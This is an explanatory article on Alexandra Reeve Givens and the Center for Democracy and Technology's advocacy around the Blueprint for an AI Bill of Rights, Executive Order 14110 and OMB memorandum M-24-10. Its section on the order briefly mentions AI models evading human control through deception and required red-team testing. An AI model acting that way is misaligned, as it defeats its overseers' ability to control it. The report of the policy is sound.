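# Alexandra Reeve Givens on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the Biden executive order on AI

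## Givens, her organisation and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Alexandra Reeve Givens is president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. She was among the more prominent outside voices on the Biden administration's AI policy, which produced a White House paper in October 2022, an executive order a year later and a set of rules for federal agencies in March 2024. The *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), to the Senate's homeland security committee, described CDT as a nonpartisan group, then 28 years old, whose work ranged from commercial data practices to government surveillance and the use of technology in schools and public programmes. That October she submitted the *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI and innovation. CDT's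 *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022) sets out model rules for hiring tools in the detail that regulators need, including audits before and during use, short disclosures to applicants and a procedure for opting out.

### What each kind of document can compel

A White House policy paper is not legally binding. Officials may follow it and companies may borrow from it, but the next administration can drop it without any formal act.

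An executive order is a written instruction from the president that federal agencies must carry out as far as the law allows. It affects private companies only indirectly, through the terms of government contracts or through powers that Congress has already given the president. A later president can revoke it with a signature. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, can issue memoranda, which also bind agencies but not companies. OMB can rewrite or withdraw these memoranda, but if a statute requires it to issue guidance on a subject, it must replace any memorandum it withdraws on that subject.

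Both houses of Congress must pass a statute, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. A statute can impose general duties on employers, landlords and software companies as well as on agencies, and it can let people sue. Undoing it takes another act of Congress or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution.

### The Blueprint and its five principles

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a policy paper, on 4 October 2022. The paper opens with a long disclaimer stating that it is non-binding, is not US government policy and creates no right enforceable in court.

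Its scope is wide all the same. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities or their access to critical services, so a simple formula that cuts off someone's benefits is in scope as much as a neural network is. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the drafters, explained the choice of words to Tech Policy Press in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The harms go beyond whatever people happen to call AI, he argued, and what they called AI in October 2022 might change by November. (ChatGPT came out on 30 November.)

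The five principles are easiest to follow through one decision. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

The principle of safe and effective systems applies before the company receives any applications. The company or its supplier should test the software in conditions similar to the company's own hiring and compare the results with its recruiters' current results. If the software does worse, the company should be ready not to use it. The data must also be relevant to the job, and a link between an item on a CV and past hiring is not enough to show that.

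The Blueprint also covers algorithmic discrimination, which OSTP defined as occurring when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. OSTP cited a real hiring tool that had learned from a workforce of mostly men and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Deleting each applicant's sex from the data would not have fixed this, because the word was a proxy, meaning that it correlates with the protected trait. OSTP therefore wanted companies to look for proxies, compare outcomes across groups before and during use, and pick the model with the least adverse impact.

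The data privacy principle limits the company to gathering only the data the decision strictly needs. Employment is one of the Blueprint's "sensitive domains", where OSTP wanted tighter limits on the reuse and sale of data. Many employers pass staff records to verification firms, which pass them on to future employers, banks and landlords. In one case, a former employee alleged that she had lost a job offer because a company had supplied a false job title.

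A job applicant who hears nothing back may not know whether a recruiter rejected her or an algorithm ranked her at the bottom. Under the notice and explanation principle, the company would tell her in advance that it uses the software and explain, with the decision or soon after, how the software contributed to it, even if other factors also played a part. The last principle, human alternatives, consideration and fallback, would let her opt out in favour of a person where appropriate, and have a person review a result she disputes. If the reviewer reverses the result, the company must also correct its automated records so that the mistake does not recur.

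### A year of consultation

OSTP spent about a year on the Blueprint. According to OSTP's *Listening to the American People*, officials co-hosted six panel discussions, held two listening sessions with more than 300 participants, set up an email address for comments and met with many companies and advocacy groups. A formal request for information drew 130 responses, including one from CDT, which also took part in the meetings.

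CDT told supporters in its October newsletter, *Today, CDT Celebrates Global Encryption Day* (2022), that the announcement built on recommendations from CDT and other advocates, and that it cited CDT research on test proctoring, "bossware" (software with which employers monitor their staff) and other surveillance technologies. The Blueprint's endnotes cite a 2020 article by Lydia X. Z. Brown, published by CDT, on how proctoring software discriminates against disabled students. Such software monitors people who sit exams remotely and flags behaviour that looks like cheating, so it can flag students who need longer breaks or who use a screen reader or dictation software. OSTP attributed the concern to the National Disabled Law Students Association and cited Brown's article alongside the association's report.

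### Her statement of 4 October 2022

Givens responded on the day of publication, and OSTP (2022) reprinted her statement two weeks later on a page of favourable reactions. She called the Blueprint, which was not binding, an important step in recognising how algorithmic systems can deepen inequality. She added that it expressed expectations for safer and fairer data practices, to which everyone who develops or deploys AI "should commit".

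She then commended the White House for considering the "diverse ways in which discrimination can occur". The Blueprint gives a range of examples. Under one lender's model, graduates of historically Black colleges paid more to refinance their student loans, even after researchers controlled for other credit factors. Airport body scanners flagged transgender travellers for extra screening more often than other travellers. A health-care algorithm estimated patients' future needs from the past cost of their care, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had less access to care and had less spent on them for the same illness. A ban on intentional bias would miss these cases because none of them required a designer who meant to discriminate.

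Her praise for "challenging inappropriate and irrelevant data uses" almost exactly matches the wording of the principle on safe and effective systems. The concern is that old data can distort new decisions. OSTP's example was a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even where crime was not highest, because its data included arrests from earlier patrols.

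She also welcomed the practical examples of what companies and agencies could do. One is a 2019 Idaho law that requires pretrial risk assessments (scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant) to be shown free of bias before they are used. Another is a questionnaire for businesses that buy software to evaluate workers. Federal regulators had also explained how hiring algorithms can violate existing disability discrimination law.

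Givens gave her warmest praise to the agency actions that the White House announced alongside the Blueprint, calling them "an impressive sweep of engagement" and a good foundation for future work. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* highlighted several of them from the accompanying fact sheet. The Department of Labor was stepping up enforcement of rules requiring employers to report surveillance of labour organising, the Department of Education promised recommendations on AI in teaching by early 2023, and the administration promised new policies on how agencies buy and use AI.

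OSTP's version of the statement has an ellipsis just before that last remark and contains no reservations. But The Record's *White House releases AI 'bill of rights' blueprint, calling for privacy protections* reported her view that the framework would work better on top of "a comprehensive federal privacy law". Givens also told the news site that she wanted the government to improve standards for AI audits, reform procurement and oversee agencies' own use of AI.

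The Record does not say whether these remarks came from the same statement, so the ellipsis may have removed them or something harmless. The rest of OSTP's page makes it plausible that the remarks were cut. The page quotes praise from ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) but omits her demand for "no loopholes or carve-outs", which Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022) quoted in full. It also quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calling the Blueprint probably the signature document of Biden's approach to algorithms. The same line also appears in Engler's (2022) article *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, whose title gives a fairer idea of his verdict.

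Privacy law was also what CDT as an organisation still wanted most. Its newsletter credited the Blueprint with recognising that federal privacy protections were an "essential supplement" to agency action, which is slightly generous. OSTP did write that the United States lacked a comprehensive framework for personal data and had only a patchwork of laws for fields such as health, education and credit. It also conceded that some of the protections it described would need new laws. But it declined to take a position on any bill, even though the American Data Privacy and Protection Act was then before Congress. That bill expired in January 2023.

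The hiring example illustrates Givens's reservation. If the ranking software puts women at the bottom, a federal agency can enforce existing civil rights law. But if the supplier trained the software on personal details bought from a data broker, there may be no federal law to stop the purchase, and a White House paper could not create one.

### Objections, and the drafters' answers

The sharpest opposition came from business. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, responded on the day the Blueprint came out with *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022). In that statement, Jordan Crenshaw argued that the United States had to protect civil rights in a way that still let it compete in AI. The Chamber's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* also complained that "The Process Was Not Stakeholder Driven".

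The best evidence against that is OSTP's record of its meetings, which lists the Chamber, the AI working group of the Chamber's technology centre, Microsoft, Meta and pymetrics, a maker of hiring software. Business was also divided on the paper, which two software trade associations, BSA and the Software and Information Industry Association, welcomed. But the Chamber had a narrower point about public comment. OSTP's formal request for information concerned biometric technologies such as face recognition, and its list of engagements shows no public comment period on a draft of the five principles. CDT had no such chance to comment either, though it liked the result.

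Civil rights groups worried about exemptions. Moore wanted the government to enforce the principles in policing and national security, where she said the harms were more common and more severe for marginalised groups. But OSTP said in a disclaimer that the principles did not limit any lawful activity of law enforcement or intelligence agencies, and that the police might have to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. It defended this by saying that these agencies remained subject to the courts, existing oversight and their own AI principles. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, saw this as a softer set of rules for the agencies with the most power over people's liberty. Givens did not address the exemptions in her reported remarks from that week.

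Engler saw real progress on finance, health care and hiring, but too little on access to education, the surveillance of workers and most uses of AI in law enforcement. His assessment is in tension with Givens's phrase "impressive sweep". CDT said the White House had cited its research on education and worker surveillance, so the drafters had taken in the evidence in those fields faster than the agencies had acted on it.

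The paper's lack of legal force underlay all of this. Khari Johnson of *Wired* called it "toothless against Big Tech". Commentators at Brookings asked, in *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, how a nonbinding roadmap would hold anyone accountable. Venkatasubramanian disputed that the drafters had aimed only at the federal government. OSTP's launch essay for the paper, *A Vision for Protecting Our Civil Rights in the Algorithmic Age* (2022), suggested how it might work without legal force: parents could put its questions to school administrators, workers could use it to argue for better conditions, and policymakers could write its measures into law.

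That is a reasonable account of how a policy paper spreads, but the job applicant depends on the employer's goodwill until somebody does the last of those things. The ACLU urged the administration to use "all levers available" to fulfil the Blueprint's promises, and Givens later made the same point. In a statement that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published before the October 2023 executive order, she called the order an opportunity to make the Blueprint "binding policy".

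## The October 2023 executive order: what she asked for and how she responded

Givens had been asking for binding rules since the spring of 2023, and between March and July her requests became more specific.

### Her requests before the order

On 8 March, Givens urged the Senate's homeland security committee to make sure OMB's guidance on agencies' own use of AI went ahead "without delay". Congress had called for that guidance in a 2020 law. She wanted agencies to draw on the Blueprint and on a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

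Givens took her examples of what could go wrong from the states. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to search for fraud. It wrongly flagged the applications of 20,000 to 40,000 people, partly because of errors in linking databases. Some had their wages garnished or went bankrupt. In Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia, courts found that algorithm-driven home care programmes had violated disabled people's right to due process.

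For the private sector, she asked agencies such as the Department of Housing and Urban Development to write guidance for their fields and to enforce existing law even in new situations. Those agencies receive complaints directly from consumers and can investigate. Buyers of AI tools, by contrast, often have to rely on the seller's claims. She cited software that rated a researcher a 73% match for a job even though the researcher had answered the English-language video interview in German.

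On 22 June she addressed the National AI Advisory Committee, outside experts who advise the government. In *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee* (2023), she said CDT was disappointed that the committee's first annual report had not endorsed the Blueprint more directly. She asked members to urge the White House to adopt its values as "formal cross-Administration policy". The committee had concentrated on resources and process, which she called the "how". She thought the Blueprint would supply the "what", by which she meant concrete expectations that protect people's rights. She also wanted agencies to defend themselves against the fraud and disinformation that cheap generative AI made easier, especially around elections and public health.

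Three weeks later she met Vice President Kamala Harris. In *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI*, Givens (2023) first asked for a single policy on how the government develops, buys, uses and funds AI, so that no agency would buy a tool without checking it for safety, effectiveness, discrimination and privacy. She said state and local governments were looking for a model to copy. She also asked for directives on particular harms. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act already forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and she proposed new rules on how grant recipients should show that they comply when they use AI. Another directive could cover hiring and management software in the federal workforce and among contractors. She also wanted agencies to issue more guidance and step up enforcement in their own sectors, perhaps with the support of a task force and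 shared technical infrastructure, so that the government would not have to catch up with companies.

CDT then joined eight other organisations in signing a letter to Biden and Harris on 3 August, issued on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023). CDT's vice president of policy, Samir Jain, was one of three named contacts. The signatories wanted the order to make the Blueprint binding on agencies, contractors and grant recipients, with implementation plans within 90 days and full compliance within a year. They allowed no exemption for the police or national security agencies. They also argued that OMB's guidance would not be enough by itself, and that following NIST's framework was no substitute for the Blueprint.

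In her last statement before the order, made to senators on 24 October, Givens asked Congress to require audits and impact assessments that companies could not satisfy by certifying themselves against vague standards. She also asked for a ban on discrimination by AI systems, baseline privacy protections, laws for particular high-risk uses, and money for research on measuring harm and for responsible use of AI in government. A president did not have the power to grant most of these requests.

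### What Biden ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and three parts of it relate to Givens's requests.

The order's most direct requirements for companies concerned the largest AI models. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on broad data and can be put to many uses. The order called them "dual-use" if they could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies developing dual-use models report their training plans, their protections against theft and the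 results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The companies did not need the government's permission to release a model. Givens had not asked the administration for the reporting duty, though in October she had suggested that Congress legislate on the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models.

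The instruction to OMB was much closer to what she wanted. Biden gave the office 150 days to issue guidance with minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. He listed six practices derived from the Blueprint and NIST's framework, to apply "where appropriate": consulting the public, assessing data quality, looking for and reducing discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use, and offering human consideration and remedies. Each agency would also have to appoint a chief AI officer.

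The civil rights provisions addressed several of the harms she had described in her March testimony. The health department had to publish a plan for states' use of algorithms in the benefits it oversees, covering notice, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Department of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for its own programmes. These instructions applied to the kind of Medicaid home care she had discussed, but not to unemployment insurance, where MiDAS had caused harm.

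| Request | Who made it | What the order provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance without delay | Givens, March | A deadline of 150 days | Met |
| Government-wide policy based on the Blueprint | Givens, June and July; August letter | Minimum practices for agencies, partly derived from it | Partly met |
| Checks on every AI tool an agency buys | Givens, July | OMB recommendations on purchases, then a way to align contracts with its guidance | Partly met |
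| Rules on how grant recipients prove they do not discriminate | Givens, July | Guidance on some state-run benefits; the health department to "consider" action on the providers it funds | Partly met |
| Directive on contractors' hiring software | Givens, July | Labor Department guidance within a year | Partly met |
| Task force and shared technology for enforcement agencies | Givens, July | A meeting of civil rights office heads within 90 days, to improve coordination | Partly met |
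| More informative public inventories of agencies' AI | August letter | OMB to expand reporting on risks | Largely met |
| Strict limits on the personal data agencies collect | August letter | A review of data that agencies buy, including from brokers | Not met |
| No exemption for police or national security | August letter | A report on AI in criminal justice; national security systems outside OMB's guidance | Not met |

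The second row is open to dispute. The Center for American Progress, which had led the August letter, said on the day of signing that the order's approach "encompasses the framework" of the Blueprint. That seems generous, because the six practices omit data privacy, one of the Blueprint's five principles (Biden dealt with it separately, and more weakly), and mention notice but not explanation. The practices also covered only agencies' own use of AI, whereas the signatories had wanted to bind contractors and grant recipients as well.

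Enforcement was another weak point. Biden's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators, which he could only "encourage" to use their powers. These include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the deceptive sales claims Givens had raised in March. Other agencies had firm deadlines, and the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported a year later that they had completed all the actions due by then, more than one hundred in total. That is a good record of compliance, but many of the actions were reports, plans or guidance, so the total is a poor measure of how many people they protected.

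### Her reactions

Givens gave the order measured approval. She told the Associated Press that the administration was "stepping up to use the levers it can control". Boak and O'Brien (2023), who reported the remark in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, noted for context that the European Union was close to passing its AI law while Congress was still in the early stages of debate. Givens named two levers: guidance and standards to influence companies, and the example the government could set in its own use of AI.

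In Marketplace's *Biden signs wide-ranging executive order on AI safeguards and regulations* (2023), Givens explained how federal purchasing could affect AI use outside government. She said that AI systems were already in use when people applied for jobs, loans, housing and public benefits, and that the government spends billions of dollars on goods and services from private companies. A contractor that wanted to sell the government an AI system would now have to prove that the system met the new standards. If the contractor sold the same product to private employers, they might get a better-tested tool without any law requiring it. But a company that never sells to the government would not face this pressure.

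Her other main comment appeared in LeadDev's *What you need to know about Biden's AI executive order* (2023). She welcomed the administration's attention to both the "emergent risks of sophisticated foundation models" and the effects AI was already having on people's rights.

In July, Givens had warned Harris that generative AI and the long-term risks of very capable models could distract from harm that was already happening. Those risks were competing for attention the week of the order, when Britain was about to host an AI safety summit with a much narrower focus on catastrophic risks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the three dangers in Biden's definition of dual-use models as "somewhat speculative" in a 2023 commentary for the center, though he noted early signs of such abilities in the best models. MiDAS had already ruined people's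 credit with far less computing than the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so an order that dealt only with the largest models would not have helped anyone in Givens's March testimony.

Harris took a similar position in London two days after the signing. She argued that discrimination by AI and threats to democracy should also count as existential threats, according to Tech Policy Press' *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2023).

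The White House (2023) again collected favourable reactions, but this time did not quote Givens. Its only entry from CDT was a tweet sent before the signing, which called the order a "new milestone" and linked to the fact sheet. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose groups had also signed the August letter, both praised the order warmly.

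### Congress and the police

CDT's own reservation was about the order's legal power. "By definition, an executive order is somewhat limited," Jain said in Digiday's *Biden's new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*, adding that it was important for Congress to act. According to Digiday, the Commerce Department could write guidance on watermarking AI-generated content but could not make companies follow it. Biden could also change how agencies handle personal data, including what they buy from brokers, but not how companies handle it. At a Senate forum on 8 November, Jain called for a privacy law that puts the burden on the companies that profit from data instead of on the people it describes, according to CDT's November newsletter, *Lessons from Young Users on Handling Unwanted Messages Online*.

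Public Knowledge, another signatory of the August letter, also thought the order's impact would be limited to what agencies could do by leading by example in purchasing and research. It wanted Congress to create an expert regulator for AI. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University, told Marketplace that parts of the order were probably within presidential authority but "potentially questionable".

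On policing, activists were much less satisfied. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, said it was unclear whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from law enforcement's use of AI. Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step* reprinted the group's warning that without "real limits" on the police, the administration would fail to address AI's biggest threats to civil rights. The order's text largely supports this criticism. It gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, police surveillance, predictive policing and other uses, and to recommend best practices. Its section on discrimination in federal programmes excluded agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers. The EU's forthcoming law, by comparison, was set to ban real-time facial recognition in public.

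The one remaining route to binding limits was OMB's guidance, which could apply the minimum practices to federal police because Biden had exempted national security systems but not federal law enforcement as a whole. State and local police would get little more than advice.

Givens did not raise policing in her reported comments on the order. In her March testimony, she had set the subject aside in a footnote, where she acknowledged "significant risks of harm" and pointed to a coalition statement on face recognition. The source for CDT's demand that the police get no exemption is therefore the August letter, which CDT signed as an organisation.

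### Whether the order would smother innovation

Industry complained that Biden had done too much. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called the order an "AI red tape wish list" that would keep new companies out of the market, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that NetChoice also argued that existing laws covered many of the concerns, and quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared that voluntary guidelines would turn into a "back-door regulatory regime".

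Industry reactions to the order were mixed. Axios noted that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to groups that had welcomed it. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had attacked the Blueprint a year earlier, said it appreciated the order's priorities.

Six days before the signing, at a Senate forum on innovation, Givens asked senators to reject the idea that "addressing AI harms is somehow counter to innovation". She gave the example of a small business owner who is choosing a hiring tool and has no good way to tell whether it discriminates. The owner risks a lawsuit, a damaged reputation and the loss of good applicants. Baseline standards would give such buyers a reason to trust what they buy. Her argument is strongest for products whose quality customers cannot judge, because without standards a company that tests its software carefully may lose sales to a cheaper rival that does not.

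It is a weaker answer to Szabo's point about new companies. Testing and paperwork cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost Google. Givens wanted public research money to help companies of all sizes meet the standards, but she did not estimate the expense. However, the order put little of that burden on start-ups. Its main direct requirement for AI developers applied to those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which very few start-ups could afford.

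Givens had been asking agencies since March to enforce existing law, so she partly agreed with NetChoice's appeal to it. She would object that rejected applicants often do not know that software assessed them, and so have no reason to complain. Thierer feared that voluntary standards would become compulsory in practice. Givens had told Marketplace that federal purchasing would make contractors prove they met the standards, so she and Thierer disagreed mostly about whether that result was desirable.

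## The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

OMB published a draft of its guidance on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and took comments until 5 December. It issued the final version, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden had allowed. The memorandum also bound independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which the order had left out. (OMB has since replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.)

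### How the memorandum worked

Harris illustrated the rules with AI that helps doctors in veterans' hospitals diagnose patients, as O'Brien reported in *VP Harris says U.S. agencies must show their AI tools aren't harming* (2024). The Department of Veterans Affairs would first have to show that the tool did not produce racially biased diagnoses.

Under the rules that OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), set out in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the department also had to include the tool in its AI use case inventory, a list of the ways it used AI. It had to update the inventory at least once a year and post a public version online.

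An agency then had to decide whether the tool affected people's rights or safety. AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed 14 groups of purposes that it presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting, with medical diagnosis on both lists. The agency's chief AI officer could override the presumption for a particular tool, but only after a written risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

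The department then had to follow the minimum practices. Before using the tool, it had to write an AI impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data. It also had to test the tool in conditions close to those of a real hospital and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. Once doctors were using the tool, the department had to monitor it, retest it at least once a year, train the staff and tell the public about it in plain language.

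Because diagnosis also affects rights, the department had to compare the tool's accuracy across demographic groups, reduce any harmful disparities and consult the people affected. It had to notify patients when the AI led to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a person and opt out. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions.

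Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive one or more of the practices, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Unlike the Blueprint, the memorandum did not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, because OMB's definition of AI excluded them. A hand-written formula that cut off someone's benefits was therefore exempt, however much harm it did. Agencies also did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud. A federal agency with a machine-learning version of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system, would have had to test it and notify the people it flagged, but would not have had to let them opt out.

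### What CDT wanted changed

CDT's *Request for Comments* (2023), a filing on the draft, welcomed the practices that OMB had taken from the Blueprint: impact assessments, human review, public notice, opt-outs and consultation with affected groups. CDT called them "essential". Most of its criticism concerned how much the draft left to each agency's judgement.

CDT's best evidence was agencies' poor record of publishing the AI inventories that an earlier executive order had required. It cited a study by Stanford legal scholars, who reviewed 220 agencies and found that three in four of those potentially required to publish an inventory had not. Some of those agencies may have had no AI to report, but of the 49 agencies in the study that were publicly known to use AI, nearly half had published nothing.

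The inventories that did exist were often of little use. One entry from the National Institutes of Health read "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats", which gives the goal but not what the AI does. A Department of Agriculture entry named several statistical techniques but no purpose. CDT wanted every entry to explain what data the system used, what it predicted or decided, who used it and how the agency would measure success. It also wanted links to the impact assessment and a record of any waiver.

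CDT doubted that officials would recognise risky systems without more help. It cited an experiment in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged who an AI system might harm and how. It also cited an inspector general's report that NASA staff had used their own definitions of AI when reporting it. CDT therefore asked OMB to keep every item on the draft lists, review the lists regularly and add examples. It also wanted the rights list to cover more uses of AI in immigration enforcement, as well as surveillance of public housing tenants and AI used against union organising. On immigration, it cited a report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had run face recognition on the driving licence photographs of one in three American adults.

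Another request was that agencies compare AI with other ways of doing the same job. Otherwise, an agency might show that a chatbot had shortened waiting times without asking whether more staff would have shortened them further.

CDT also suggested that agencies or their suppliers search for a "less discriminatory algorithm." Two equally accurate models can treat demographic groups quite differently, and CDT cited research finding that an equally accurate but less discriminatory alternative almost always exists. It argued that the search adds little work because developers usually build and compare several candidate models anyway.

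Missing data is a harder problem, because an agency cannot compare results by race if it does not know people's race. CDT cited a review in which 21 of 25 agencies said missing demographic data was holding back their equity plans. Some officials preferred not to look for disparities because they feared lawsuits. CDT wanted guidance on how to collect demographic data safely and when to estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates can get the size of a disparity wrong but are still useful for finding which group fares worse.

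CDT asked for a strong presumption against granting waivers. It borrowed the idea from court rulings on agencies that skip public consultation on new regulations by claiming "good cause". Judges have rejected unsupported claims of an emergency and appeals to an agency's own efficiency goals, and CDT thought that a delay the agency itself caused should not justify a waiver either.

Finally, CDT wanted agencies to test products before buying them. Federal technology contracts typically run for five years, so an agency that learns after signing that a tool does not work may be stuck with it. CDT proposed a standard questionnaire for suppliers, live demonstrations, and a legal review of every contract for rights- or safety-impacting AI. Givens had asked Harris for similar measures in July.

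In January 2024 CDT and eight other groups combined their requests in CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation*, which lists what each group had asked for. Waivers were the most widely shared concern. Eight of the nine groups wanted tighter rules on waivers, and the ninth, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wanted a yearly report on whether agencies were granting them appropriately. Four groups, including CDT and the ACLU, asked OMB to cover federally funded programmes.

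The ACLU, the Brennan Center for Justice, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Legal Defense Fund made the request to reconsider the exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. CDT signed the joint summary, but in its own filing it had asked only for the inventory to include a classified annex that congressional committees and other overseers could read.

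### Cameras in public housing

CDT's main example of harm from federal grants came from a *Washington Post* investigation published in May 2023. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had given local housing authorities emergency grants for safety and security. Some authorities spent the money on surveillance cameras, many of them with face recognition. HUD had intended the cameras for monitoring crime, but the authorities also used them to watch tenants, catch lease violations unrelated to safety, and evict people.

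If HUD had operated these cameras itself, the draft would probably have covered them. OMB's *AI in Government Memo Public Comment* (2023), a copy of the draft, lists face matching for surveillance and "tenant screening or controls" among the rights-impacting purposes. HUD would have had to list the system, test whether it misidentified some groups more than others, consult tenants and notify anyone it harmed. A tenant facing eviction could have asked for a person to review the case.

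But the draft applied only to AI that a federal agency developed, used or bought, or that others did on its behalf. It did not cover AI that local bodies bought for themselves with federal money. The housing authorities were buying their cameras this way, so HUD had nothing to list or assess, and nobody needed a waiver.

CDT proposed naming tenant surveillance on the rights list. It also proposed making chief AI officers responsible for the risks of AI that their agencies funded, and having agencies check grants for such AI against the minimum practices before paying out. HUD later advised that these uses were not eligible for the emergency grants, but by then housing authorities had already evicted tenants.

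In the final version, OMB added "monitoring tenants in the context of public housing" to the list. It left grants out, apart from encouraging agencies in a footnote to consider the minimum practices when setting funding criteria. The rules would therefore still not have covered the same cameras. Since local authorities run public housing, the new entry applied to few federal uses.

### What OMB accepted and refused

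OMB received 208 submissions and explained its decisions in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It handled CDT's main requests as follows.

| CDT's request | Final memorandum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List tenant surveillance in public housing | Listed as rights-impacting | Adopted |
| Publish waivers with the reasons for them | Public summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows | Adopted |
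| Fuller inventories | Rights- and safety-impacting uses labelled; no set content for descriptions | Partly adopted |
| More immigration enforcement on the list | Forecasting of migration added; use of credit bureau data not named | Partly adopted |
| Comparison with non-AI options | Expected only where an agency cannot measure the benefit in numbers | Partly adopted |
| Vendor checks before purchase | Recommendations only | Partly adopted |
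| Strong presumption against waivers | Same two grounds as in the draft | Refused |
| Cover federal grants | Encouragement in a footnote | Refused |
| List AI used against union activity | Not listed; agencies must consult affected federal workers | Refused |
| Search for less discriminatory algorithms | No such requirement | Refused |

OMB left out grants because it read the order and the two laws behind the memorandum, fairly, as concerning agencies' own use of AI. In their August letter, CDT and its allies had asked Biden to bind grant recipients in the order itself. He did not, which left OMB little room to do so.

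OMB's answer on non-AI options was less convincing. It replied that the draft already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task. But it also quietly changed the test for agencies that could not quantify a benefit, from showing that AI was "a good fit" to showing that it was "better suited" than the alternatives. Agencies that could quantify the benefit did not have to make this comparison.

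On demographic data, OMB said changing how it applied the privacy and paperwork laws was beyond the memorandum's scope, and asked agencies to work with data they could readily obtain. Some commenters had objected to the government collecting more data about people's race or sex, so OMB had to settle a conflict. But its solution weakened the test for disparities in the agencies that knew least about the people they served. CDT had warned against treating missing data as a "free pass".

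OMB put off binding rules on contracts because the law required it to deal with those separately. In the meantime, an agency had to test a rights-impacting tool before using it, but could sign the contract before testing. In response to some of the labour requests, OMB pointed to principles that the Labor Department was still writing.

The final inventory rules required more disclosure than the draft. The draft had required agencies to publish entries only "to the extent practicable", a phrase CDT wanted OMB to define narrowly. The final inventory rule dropped the phrase. Agencies also had to publish totals for uses they kept off the public list, whereas Young's draft (2023) had asked only the Defense Department for such totals, and only for OMB to see. But OMB refused to make agencies publish their impact assessments or other AI documents, because existing laws restricted what they could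 release.

OMB also gave agencies four more months after many complaints from industry and other commenters that the original deadline of 1 August was too tight.

### Waivers, the police and national security

Givens's own view of the final memorandum is hard to find. O'Brien quoted her in the Associated Press report on the order in October, but did not quote her on the memorandum. The requests in CDT's December filing are the best available guide to the organisation's position.

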